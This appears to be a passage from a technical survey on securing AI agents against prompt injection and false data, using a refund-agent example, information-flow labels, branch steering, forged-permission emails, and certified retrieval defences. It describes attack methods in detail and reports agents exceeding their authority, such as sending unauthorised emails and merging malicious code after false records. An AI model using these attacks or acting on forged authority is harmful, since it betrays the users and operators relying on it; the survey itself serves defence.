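where *U*in stands for the untrusted inputs, and *T*in and *T*out for the trusted inputs and outputs. Suppose a program outputs 1 when an untrusted bit and a trusted bit differ, and 0 when they match. Anyone who knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted one from the output, so the contamination is 1 bit.

The total contamination from repeated runs can be less than the sum of the contamination from each run. If one run lets through the last bit of an untrusted number and the next lets through the last two bits of the same number, the total is 2 bits, not 3. But if the attacker can supply a new value each time, each run gives the attacker a new choice.

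Clarkson and Schneider distinguish contamination from *suppression*, the loss of correct information. An attacker who adds a false line to a list of orders only contaminates the list, but one who overwrites a genuine line also suppresses information. A limit on contamination therefore does not guarantee that the correct information survives.

Average contamination has the same weakness as an expected-loss bound, because it depends on how often each input occurs. If a quarantined model outputs "yes" for 98% of damage claims, its answers carry only about 0.14 bits each on average. But an attacker who can get either answer controls one full bit. The worst-case bound is log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of possible values.

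### Restricting what untrusted data can express

FIDES includes an exception based on this idea. Its labels rank types of data by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A policy can then let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence an important action but block free text from the same email. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their AgentDojo tests, so the results above don't measure its safety or usefulness. Garby and colleagues object that the exception makes audits harder, because an auditor can't tell from a particular run whether a value that got through was an intended exception or a leak. In LLMbda, the programmer has to write each endorsement explicitly.

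*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built around such restrictions. The quarantined model can show the planner only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. For the shopping agent, it scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly the review supports the product and on how relevant it is. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent receives a list of time slots. The bug-fixing agent receives a category of bug and the positions of suspicious lines of code, but never the bug report itself.

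| Agent | Successful attacks, without → with restriction | Clean tasks completed, without → with restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The restriction did not reduce the first two agents' performance because scores and time slots contain most of the information their tasks need. A bug report often explains the problem in ways that a list of line numbers cannot. Deciding what the bug-fixing agent should receive also took considerable trial and error.

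Their security argument depends more on the data's form than on its quantity, because a number is not an instruction and gives the planner nothing to follow. But a whole number with no upper limit can encode any text, and an attacker might get the planner to decode it. The researchers limit the length of lists for this reason. Restricting the range of each number also limits how much information it can carry. Two scores from 0 to 10 allow 121 combinations, or about 6.9 bits per review.

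Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent deception. A false bug report can still send the agent to the wrong file, and a reviewer can still give a good product a score of zero. Taking the median of the review scores helps, because one dishonest review among many barely changes it. That protection comes from how the planner combines the scores, and would be lost if the attacker wrote most of the reviews.

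### Why fewer bits may not mean less harm

Suppose the shop lets the quarantined model return one of four reason codes: damaged, wrong item, late or missing. The code carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the model could instead return any amount from $0.00 to $200.00 in whole cents, there would be 20,001 possible values, and the amount would carry log₂ 20,001 ≈ 14.3 bits. In the table, the order costs $200, and a yes or any reason code leads to a full refund.

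| What the quarantined model returns | Possible values | Bits | Greatest loss on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | $200 |
| Reason code | 4 | 2 | $200 |
| Amount up to $200.00 | 20,001 | 14.3 | $200 |
| Amount up to $20.00 | 2,001 | 11.0 | $20 |

Reducing 14.3 bits to 2 doesn't change the worst case, because the attacker needs only one value that triggers a full refund. An amount of up to $20 gives the attacker far more choice than a reason code does, but limits the loss to a tenth as much. If *V* is the set of values that can get through and *H*(*v*) is the harm that *v* leads to, the harm is at most the largest *H*(*v*) for any *v* in *V*, whereas the number of bits depends only on the size of *V*.

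As the attacker makes more claims, the number of ways to combine them also grows exponentially, while the greatest possible loss grows linearly. With 50 orders and four possible reason codes for each, the attacker can choose among 4⁵⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰, combinations of codes, but the loss is at most $200 per order, or $10,000 in total.

A low bit count is useful mainly because it lets people check every outcome. The shop can work out what happens for each of the four reason codes and decide whether it could accept that result if the code were false. It might pay automatically for late parcels, where the compensation is small, and send claims of damage to staff. Nobody can do this for every possible email. The shop would need a rule for amounts that covers all the values at once, such as the payment software's $200 limit.

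### Labels in saved memory

An agent that saves notes can carry an attacker's influence into later sessions, as happened in the Copilot attack described earlier. Suppose an email persuades the refund agent to save the note "manager has approved refunds without photographs for this customer". A month later, the order lookup returns the note along with the price. If the database stored only the text, with no record of the email's influence, the software may label the note as trusted because it came from the shop's own records.

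To prevent this, the database must store the label with the note. In the formal model behind FIDES, every stored value has a label. When a tool writes to storage, the new value gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. The note would therefore still be labeled untrusted a month later, and a policy could stop it from influencing a refund. Dongol's proofs assume that a new session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted content, so they do not apply to an agent whose memory carries over.

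Cryptography can protect saved memory from tampering, but it cannot replace labels. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that links each change in an agent's memory to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The system can detect changes made outside authorised operations. It would not by itself expose the false note about the manager, because the agent saved that note through an authorised operation.

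Once labels are stored, low trust can spread through the whole system. In 1977, MITRE considered a policy that lowers a file's trust level whenever a less trusted program changes it, and warned that careless use would eventually bring every program and file down to the lowest level that anyone had read. The shop can slow this down by labelling each field separately, so that an untrusted note does not lower the label on the price next to it. Staff can also endorse notes worth keeping after checking them against something other than the customer's email.

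Bit limits also have to carry over between sessions. If an attacker can save a new reason code with four possible values (2 bits) in each of ten sessions, the agent's memory will hold 20 attacker-controlled bits, enough for more than a million combinations. A budget that reset each session would never count more than 2 of those bits at a time.

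## What false information can still do inside an approved plan

The refund program described earlier ran every line as its planner wrote it and still paid $180 for an intact lamp. A fixed plan limits which actions can run, and labels record which values came from a stranger, but the shop can't use either to check whether the stranger's claims are true.

False information can cause harm inside an approved plan in three ways. It can supply a false argument, such as a fraudster's account number on a supplier's invoice. It can supply a false condition, which makes the program take a branch meant for other circumstances (branch steering). It can also supply false authority, such as a forged approval.

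### Three ways to get a wrongful refund

Suppose the shop also reimburses repairs. The program asks the quarantined model for the total on the customer's repair bill and pays that amount. An attacker who spent $15 on a repair sends a bill for $190, and the program pays $190, which is within the $200 limit. A policy that accepts only amounts from the shop's own records would block this payment, but it would also block every honest reimbursement, because the shop has no record of what a repair cost.

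The forged photograph of the lamp makes only one value false, the "yes" in the condition that selects the refund branch. The order number and price are correct. In a system of several agents, a false tool result can also determine which planned requests one agent sends to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues class this as branch steering, which their protocol does not prevent.

As an example of false authority, suppose the plan skips the photograph when a manager has approved the refund. The attacker's email quotes a forged message from a manager, the quarantined model reports an approval, and the program pays. The approval looks like any other condition in the code, but the shop could verify it, because a real approval would leave a trace in the shop's own systems. The shop can't check a claim that a lamp arrived broken in the same way, because its systems hold no evidence of that.

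### Text that passes for the system's own data

An attacker can also make a false claim look as if it came from a trusted source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a model treats the attacker's text as trusted data, such as the sender of an email or the record of an earlier tool call. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on the attacker's false information.

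These attacks work because tools often return trusted and untrusted fields together. Ordinary software separates the fields by exact rules, but a language model reads the whole record as text and may mistake a fake field in the body of a message for a trusted one.

The researchers' three attacks on commercial agents correspond to the three routes. A false identifier led web-browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click a button the attacker chose. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command that appeared to come from the project's maintainer. The same three merged malicious code after a false record convinced them they had already reviewed it. The coding agents asked the user for approval first, but they repeated the false information in their explanations, so the user had little reason to refuse.

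With no defence, the attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on structured records across six models, and 33.3% to 100% on web page elements. In a separate test of an agent with existing defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50.0%.

Choi and colleagues argue that neither a fixed plan nor a quarantined model prevents these attacks, because the quarantined model can pass a false value to the next planned step. The refund program is partly protected because ordinary code takes `email.sender` from the mail server, so a false sender name inside the message has no effect. But if the program gave the quarantined model the whole email and asked who had approved the refund, a forged name could deceive the model.

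One defence adds an unpredictable code to the name of each trusted field. It cut the attacks' success rate on structured records to 3% or less for all six models. On web page elements, it cut the rate to zero unless the attacker guessed the code. The defence can't protect free text, which has no named fields.

### Branch steering on a computer screen

Foerster and colleagues introduced the term "branch steering" in January 2026, along with a version of CaMeL for computer use. In their system, a vision model's answers about the screen determine which branch of the plan runs. The attacker they consider controls only part of a web page, such as an advertisement, but knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. That requires considerable knowledge, but many browsing plans share routines, such as closing a cookie notice, which makes them easier to predict.

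In one experiment, fake screen elements inside an advertisement sent the agent to a website the attacker controlled. In another, an altered advertisement image made the vision model choose a link to a particular drug when the user had asked for a database of natural products. The model's output included a plausible reason for the choice. The second attack required access to the vision model's inner workings. In both cases the agent carried out a step already in its plan, but on the wrong object.

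The researchers tried two cross-checks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. In the second, another model inspected the screenshot and the vision model's answer.

| Cross-check | Fake-element attacks flagged | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure and a second model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

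The rows do not show which check is better, because the second faced a more advanced version of the attack. The samples are also small. Nearly all the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices, which shows how hard it is to recognise a fake one. The altered image got past both checks. With both checks in place, the agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

The fixed plan still limited what the attacker could achieve. One false answer during a routine step was enough to send the agent to a malicious website. To steal money, the attacker would need a logged-in user whose task already included a payment, and at least two consistent false answers, for example about the recipient and the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker would need a plan that both read the data and sent something out. The refund agent is more exposed because its job is to pay customers,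 and a single false "yes" is enough to make it pay.

### Limits on each branch

In a larger test in October 2026, a fixed plan offered little protection against attacks designed to work inside it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 101 tasks, ranging from bank transfers to changes in drug doses. On the 74 attack set-ups that both agents could run, 90.5% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the fixed-plan agent.

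The benchmark includes a group of attacks meant to add an action outside the plan, and 89% of them succeeded against the fixed-plan agent. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the harmful outcome occurs, however the agent got there, so these results do not necessarily break the guarantee. But they suggest that an attacker can sometimes reach the same outcome through steps the plan already allows.

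The proposed remedy, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, a branch that posts a comment might be allowed to send requests only to one project's comment page. Software between the agent and the network then checks each web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. None of the benchmark's 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which retained 97% of the fixed-plan agent's performance on tasks without attacks.

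A model writes these limits and can make mistakes. When the researchers compared its limits with their own in 30 cases, 28 were right, one blocked a legitimate operation and one allowed an unauthorised one. The limits also need a description of what each website's requests do. In a separate test without such descriptions, COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. COBRA also can't check some important values because they never appear in a request. If a checkout page sends only item numbers, for example, COBRA can't check the total price the agent saw on the screen.

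COBRA does not verify whether a branch's condition is true. It could ensure that the refund agent's refund branch pays only the recorded price to the original card, but the forged photograph would still lead the agent to take that branch.

### Claims that someone has given permission

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well software and models handle false claims of authority. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause stated that the user, a manager or company policy had already authorised the assistant to act, while in the other it said, for example, that an automated reply would be fine.

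Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely distinguish the attack emails from the harmless ones. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless email, so guessing would score 0.5. The emails contained none of the phrases these classifiers look for, and nothing in an email reveals whether the permission it mentions is real. The low scores therefore reflect the limits of inspecting text more than the quality of these two products.

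The researchers also gave two open models read-only tasks, such as summarising emails, along with a tool for sending mail. Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. For SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist prompt injection, the rates were 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim of authority raised the rates only slightly, and both models often exceeded their instructions without it.

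#### An attacker that learns from each refusal

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to fool at first. In 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised any replies, the original emails got it to send a reply in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had another instance of the same model rewrite the emails using feedback on each failure, with up to 15 attempts in each of three runs. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and the first rewritten email worked in 61.4% of cases.

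The most common successful tactic was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission. In one case, the assistant correctly attributed the original email's claim to an outsider. After the email was rewritten to use this tactic, the assistant treated the permission as something the user had explicitly stated.

The best emails also worked on other models without further changes. They succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could develop emails on one model and use them against another.

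These rates apply to an assistant with unusual freedom. Its instructions told it to send emails without asking the user when it judged this appropriate, and any email it sent counted as a success for the attacker. If the assistant had to show the user each draft before sending it, the attacker would also have to get the email past the user.

The researchers tried a version of the attack that relied on persuasion instead of invented permission, for example by warning that a client might leave. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but some of those emails broke the rules of the test by claiming the user had agreed.

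#### Permission that spreads to another request

An agent can misjudge its authority even when nobody lies to it. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request within the agent's authority, such as creating a ticket, and one outside it, such as confirming a commitment to an external supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user also said that external messages needed the user's approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

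Agents also complied with fewer out-of-scope requests after handling legitimate ones. In 300 scenarios, the researchers delegated a type of work to an agent and then sent it a request outside that scope. With no history, the three models tested complied between 29.9% and 36.2% of the time. After the agents had handled some legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The researchers warn that an attacker who can shape those early requests could teach the agent a wider scope.

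### Contextual integrity and the case for isolation

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these failures with *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. The theory holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a shop may give a customer's address to a courier but not to another customer. Which norm applies depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared (the *transmission principle*).

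Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. In their version, the transmission principle is the authority for the action. An attacker can falsify that authority by forging an approval, or falsify the first of the theory's five parameters by forging the sender's name. The attacker can also leave all five parameters unchanged and argue that the action serves the user's interests.

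They object to isolation because a system that ignores everything an email claims about permission will ignore true approvals along with false ones. They also prove that an agent which receives the same evidence for a true approval as for a false one cannot always accept the true one and reject the false one.

In a small test, COBRA detected in 11 tasks that it lacked a value it could trust and asked the user. When the user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when there was no attack. When the user told it to use the record on file, it completed none of them, even when the record was genuine. No attack succeeded in either case.

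Defenders of isolation can reply that it still removes a whole class of attack. The 96.7% result came from an agent that could decide to send an email after reading one. If a planner had written a fixed plan for "summarise my inbox", it would have had no step for sending mail, and no forged permission could have added one. Zingrillo and colleagues also report that fixed plans alone prevented all 51 prompt-injection attacks they took from OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-use agents.

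A designer can still use approvals under isolation. The planner can write a branch for them, as in the refund example, but then a forged approval can select that branch too. The shop can at least see in advance which branches depend on what a stranger says. This works for a refund agent with a handful of branches, but less well for an assistant with open-ended tasks, whose planner may not foresee that an approval will matter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating instructions from data is justified in simple uses, so the disagreement is about how much future agents will be asked to do.

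### Attacks close to the user's own task

The closest evidence on newer models comes from NTBench, the October 2026 benchmark used in the tests by Gong and colleagues described earlier. Its *near-target* injections are designed to produce a plausible result that is wrong or harmful. In a banking example, the user wants to set up a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay Spotify, 50.0. In the near-target injection, the attacker asks for 51.0 instead, whereas in an ordinary "fixed-target" injection, the attacker asks the agent to change the user's password.

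The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, first for fixed-target attacks and then for near-target attacks that aimed for an incorrect result.

| Model | Language tasks | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% → 33.0% | 2.3% → 32.4% | 2.1% → 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% → 19.2% | 1.5% → 7.5% | 0% → 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% → 9.6% | 1.5% → 10.9% | 1.0% → 16.8% |

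The same pattern held for all seven models in the study. The attacks were not adapted to any model, so a determined attacker might do better. But GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its reasoning switched off and two other models ran with it set to low, and more reasoning might have helped them notice the errors. In the agent tests, a near-target attack could succeed as soon as the model made the wrong tool call, while a fixed-target attack had to change the simulated environment. This difference may exaggerate the gap between the two attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but not on the language tasks.

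Attacks that aimed for a harmful result succeeded less often than those that aimed for an incorrect one. On language tasks, attacks aiming for harm succeeded 13.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.3% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 4.1% against Claude Opus 5. Low susceptibility to one kind of attack did not guarantee low susceptibility to the other, since Claude Opus 5 accepted incorrect results twice as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash.

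Gong and colleagues tested agents without added defences, but their examples show where a fixed plan would help. A plan for setting up a payment has no step that changes a password, so the fixed-target attack would fail. Changing the payment amount from 50.0 to 51.0 needs no extra step, so the plan alone would not prevent it. If the program read the amount directly from the bank's record of the last Spotify payment, an instruction hidden elsewhere in the transaction list could not alter it. If a quarantined model read the whole list and reported the amount, it could return 51.0, and a spending cap of 100 would let the payment through.

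## Checking claims against independent sources

A program that follows a fixed plan can still use a false amount if it relies on one source for that amount. With enough sources for the same fact, the system can find the truth even if an attacker controls some of them.

### The 2*q* + 1 rule

Suppose *n* sources report a parcel's delivery date, an attacker controls at most *q* of them, and every honest source reports the true date. The true date gets at least *n* − *q* votes and a false date gets at most *q*. A majority vote is therefore right whenever

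*n* − *q* > *q*, which means *n* ≥ 2*q* + 1.

Tolerating one false source takes three sources, and tolerating two takes five.

If up to *q* sources may be false, no method can always find the truth from only 2*q* sources. Suppose there are two sources, one of which may be false, and one reports 3 March while the other reports 5 March. Either date could be true, and the system receives the same two reports in both cases. Any rule it uses must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

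A system needs fewer sources if it only has to avoid acting on a false date. Among *q* + 1 sources at least one is honest, so if they all agree, the date is correct. However, an attacker who controls one source can block every decision by making that source disagree.

Honest sources may also disagree. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes eight honest agents judging a claim. Five vote that the evidence is insufficient, and three vote that it supports the claim. Two hostile agents also vote "support", which makes the result 5–5, and the protocol's tie-break rule certifies "support", the honest minority's view. The eight honest agents could easily outvote the two hostile ones if they all agreed. When they don't, the correct answer's lead among honest votes must be greater than the number of hostile agents, and here both were 2.

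### Recovering a physical state from false sensors

The sensors in a power network measure different quantities, so they can't simply vote. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the counting rule to such systems. In their model, a system's state *x* changes according to known equations, and its *p* sensors produce the readings *y*:

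*x*(*t* + 1) = *A x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes at each step, *C* describes what each sensor measures, and *e* is what the attacker adds to the readings. The attacker can add any amount to up to *q* sensors' readings, but the set of attacked sensors stays the same. The task is to work out the starting state from *T* rounds of readings.

Take two possible starting states that differ by *z*. Only sensors that respond to this difference can help tell them apart. If at most 2*q* sensors respond, they can be divided into two groups of at most *q*. The attacker can then produce the same readings from one state by falsifying one group, and from the other state by falsifying the other group. Recovery is therefore possible exactly when, for every nonzero *z*,

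|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*^(*T*−1)*z*)| > 2*q*

Here "supp" means the set of sensors with a nonzero reading, so the left side counts the sensors that would respond to *z* at least once in the *T* rounds.

For example, suppose a cart moves along a track at constant speed, and its state consists of its position and speed. It has two position sensors and one speed sensor. If two states differ only in position, the speed sensor gives the same reading for both, so only the two position sensors respond. Two is not greater than 2 × 1, so the system can't tolerate even one false sensor. With three position sensors, it can tolerate one, because all three respond immediately to a difference in position and one step later to a difference in speed.

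The count can never exceed *p*, so the number of false sensors must be less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all possible systems reach this limit, but engineered systems can tolerate far fewer false sensors. They simulated a power network with 35 sensors, for which the limit is 17. One sensor measured a generator's rotor angle, and nobody could recover the network's state without it, so an attacker who could choose which sensor to falsify would need only that one.

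The ideal version of the method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. This can take far too long to compute, so the simulations used a faster approximation. With the rotor-angle sensor protected, the approximation recovered the state in all 200 simulations when up to four sensors were false, and in more than 90% when up to 12 were. These figures come from sampled attacks, so a careful attacker might do better.

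A controller can't avoid the problem by working directly from the readings. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any controller can stabilise the system quickly enough despite *q* false sensors, it is also possible to recover the state despite them. Their model leaves out measurement noise, which in practice lets an attacker make small changes to the readings without setting off an alarm.

### Certified answers from retrieved passages

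Many AI systems answer questions using *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which retrieves passages from the web or a database and gives them to a language model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how often false passages fooled a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a fact-checking task. The rate was 0.4% with no false passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so a false passage can affect only the answer drawn from it. This suits most such attacks, which need only one false passage. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a single false passage was enough in 17 of the 27 cases where the system gave the attacker's answer, and only 7 cases depended on a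 combination with genuine passages.

#### An example with ten passages

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose a system retrieves ten honest passages and the correct answer is A. In order of search rank, the model's separate answers are:

A, A, A, B, A, A, none, A, B, none

An attacker who gets *k*′ false passages into the top ten pushes out the *k*′ lowest-ranked honest passages. The answer is certified if A's lead among the remaining honest votes is greater than *k*′.

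| False passages (*k*′) | Honest passages left | Honest votes, A–B | Lead | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6–2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 6–1 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 5–1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 5–1 | 4 | No |

Four false passages could all produce the answer B and force a 5–5 tie. If all ten honest passages had supported A, the system would have tolerated four false ones, consistent with the 2*q* + 1 rule. The certificate holds whatever the false passages contain, including injected instructions, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

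Computing the certificate requires knowing the right answer and which passages are honest. Certified accuracy can therefore be measured only on a test set, as the share of questions the system would answer correctly against every attacker limited to *k*′ passages. In live use, the operator can check only the votes cast. If the winner leads by more than *k*′ votes and the attacker controls no more than *k*′ passages, the honest passages alone would have chosen the same answer, though they could all be mistaken.

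#### Certified and measured accuracy

Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model answer using only these keywords. A false passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, so software can list every set of keywords that could remain after an attack, run the model on each set, and record the worst result.

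Xiang and colleagues tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, with ten passages, of which at most one was false. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 78% to 81% without an attack, and certified accuracy was 69% to 71%. On short-answer questions, accuracy was 53% to 71% without an attack, and certified accuracy was 26% to 38%. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were false.

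Certified accuracy can be much lower than accuracy under known attacks. On one set of short-answer questions, the keyword version with Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 38% but answered 72% of the questions correctly under each of two attacks. The difference could mean that the certificate is too conservative or the attacks were weak.

#### Later systems

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliabilityRAG* that counting keywords loses too much information. Their system also gets a separate answer from each passage, but then uses a second model to find answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict, and breaks ties in favor of passages with higher search ranks. If the second model never makes a mistake, this works whenever fewer than half the passages are false.

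If the checker is imperfect, the proof applies only when at most one passage in five is false and there are enough passages. It also assumes that the checker's chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest answers is below 1/(2*m), where *m* is the number of honest passages. For eight honest passages, that limit is 6.25%. The checker that Shen and colleagues used makes errors on about 9% of cases in a standard test. That figure includes other kinds of error, so it isn't directly comparable to the limit, but the assumption may well fail in practice.

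*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of passages instead of single ones, and requires more than half of all possible groups to be free of false passages. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. Two false passages leave 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21, which is less than half, so the method tolerates two. It guarantees a limit on how far false passages can shift the numerical representation of the text that the model receives, but does not guarantee a correct answer. In one test with 20% of the passages poisoned, accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time.

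*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for false passages by measuring how each one changes the internal state of a separate model, and discards those that differ most from the majority. The paper compares several defences on the same questions. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with one false passage in ten during attacks.

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy, clean → attacked | Attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy, clean → attacked | Attack success |
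|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% → 56% | 38% | 76% → 43% | 51% |
| RobustRAG | 67% → 68% | 6% | 55% → 64% | 23% |
| TrustRAG | 81% → 80% | 9% | 71% → 67% | 19% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% → 68% | 3% | 61% → 60% | 6% |

Each test used 100 questions, so small differences mean little. RobustRAG loses the most accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one passage. TrustRAG also uses information from the model's training, which helps answer questions about widely documented subjects, such as famous mountains, but not questions about particular events, such as whether a parcel arrived.

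RAGSentinel's guarantee requires that most passages be honest and that honest and false passages have clearly different effects. When four of the ten passages were false, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly. Most passages were still honest, so the difference in effects was probably not clear enough.

Retrieving more passages helps a system outvote false ones only if the extra passages are relevant. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that most questions in its test had no more than five relevant clean texts. In a majority vote, five clean texts can outnumber at most four false ones, however many passages the system retrieves.

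### Authentication

An attacker who can impersonate honest sources doesn't need to control them. Authentication prevents this by establishing who made a claim.

A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If managers signed their approvals, a customer could not forge one or change the amount on a real one from $180 to $2,000. The signature should cover the order number, amount and date, or the customer could reuse an old approval.

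If the supposed sender can't sign messages, the shop can contact that person at an address it already has. When an email gives a new bank account for a supplier, staff should call the number in the supplier's file, not the number in the email. Seymour Cash, the supervisor agent in the vending trial, asked the reporter to get a colleague's confirmation herself, when a proper callback would have meant contacting the colleague directly.

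The shop can also check claims against a record that the attacker cannot write to, such as the shop's own list of approvals. The delivery note in an order record isn't an independent source, because the customer typed it.

A signed claim can still be false, because the signature only proves who sent it. For example, a manager may sign an approval after seeing a forged photograph. Fawzi and colleagues point out that an attack on a sensor can target either the device or its communication link. Signing the readings protects only the link. An attacker who holds a flame to a thermometer will make it send a false temperature with a valid signature.

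### When sources are not independent

The number *q* must count every source that a single attacker can influence. If ten websites copy one false report, a majority vote treats it as ten reports. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) address this for actions such as paying an invoice by accounting for shared upstream sources when they limit how much an attacker can corrupt. If an invoice, a spreadsheet and a calendar entry all contain an account number from the same email, they count as one source for that number. A realistic injection fooled four of the five current models in their tests.

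#### One attacker behind many sources

An attacker can also create many sources that look unrelated, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) contains groups of six passages that support the same false answer in different words. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) checks whether different documents support a claim, but one author can write several documents. An attacker can even fake agreement within a single document. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a passage that cites several supposedly independent authorities, though RobustRAG would count that passage only once.

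*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyses four algorithms that give more weight to sources with a good record, and finds that a coalition of fake sources can still win because their weights add up.

Attackers can evade a defence that looks for suspicious similarity by making their fakes differ. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested defences for hospitals that train a model together by sharing updates. Once fake hospitals formed a majority, taking the median of the updates gave the fakes' values. Ignoring participants with near-identical updates worked even when 60% were fake, but it failed when the attacker added random noise to each fake update, because the fakes then resembled each other less than the honest hospitals did. Checking each participant's identity is more reliable because it limits how many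 fakes can join.

#### Models with the same blind spots

Asking several models to judge the same evidence helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each misjudge 10% of claims. A majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always err together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. An attacker can add to these shared errors by searching for inputs that fool several models, such as the false claims of permission and the altered advertisement described earlier.

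Even if the models had no errors in common, three models looking at one forged photograph would still be relying on a single source.

### What the refund agent can check

Many of the facts in a refund claim appear in records that the customer cannot change.

| Customer's claim | Where the shop can check it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid $180" | Payment company's record | The record may be wrong or compromised |
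| "A manager approved $2,000" | Shop's list of approvals | Someone may have deceived the manager |
| "The parcel never arrived" | Carrier's tracking record | The driver may have made a mistake, or a thief may have taken the parcel |
| "The lamp arrived broken" | No independent record | Only the customer saw it arrive |

The carrier may also have a doorstep photograph and the van's location. These can expose a careless mistake, but a dishonest driver might falsify all of them, so the shop should treat them as one source when it calculates *q*.

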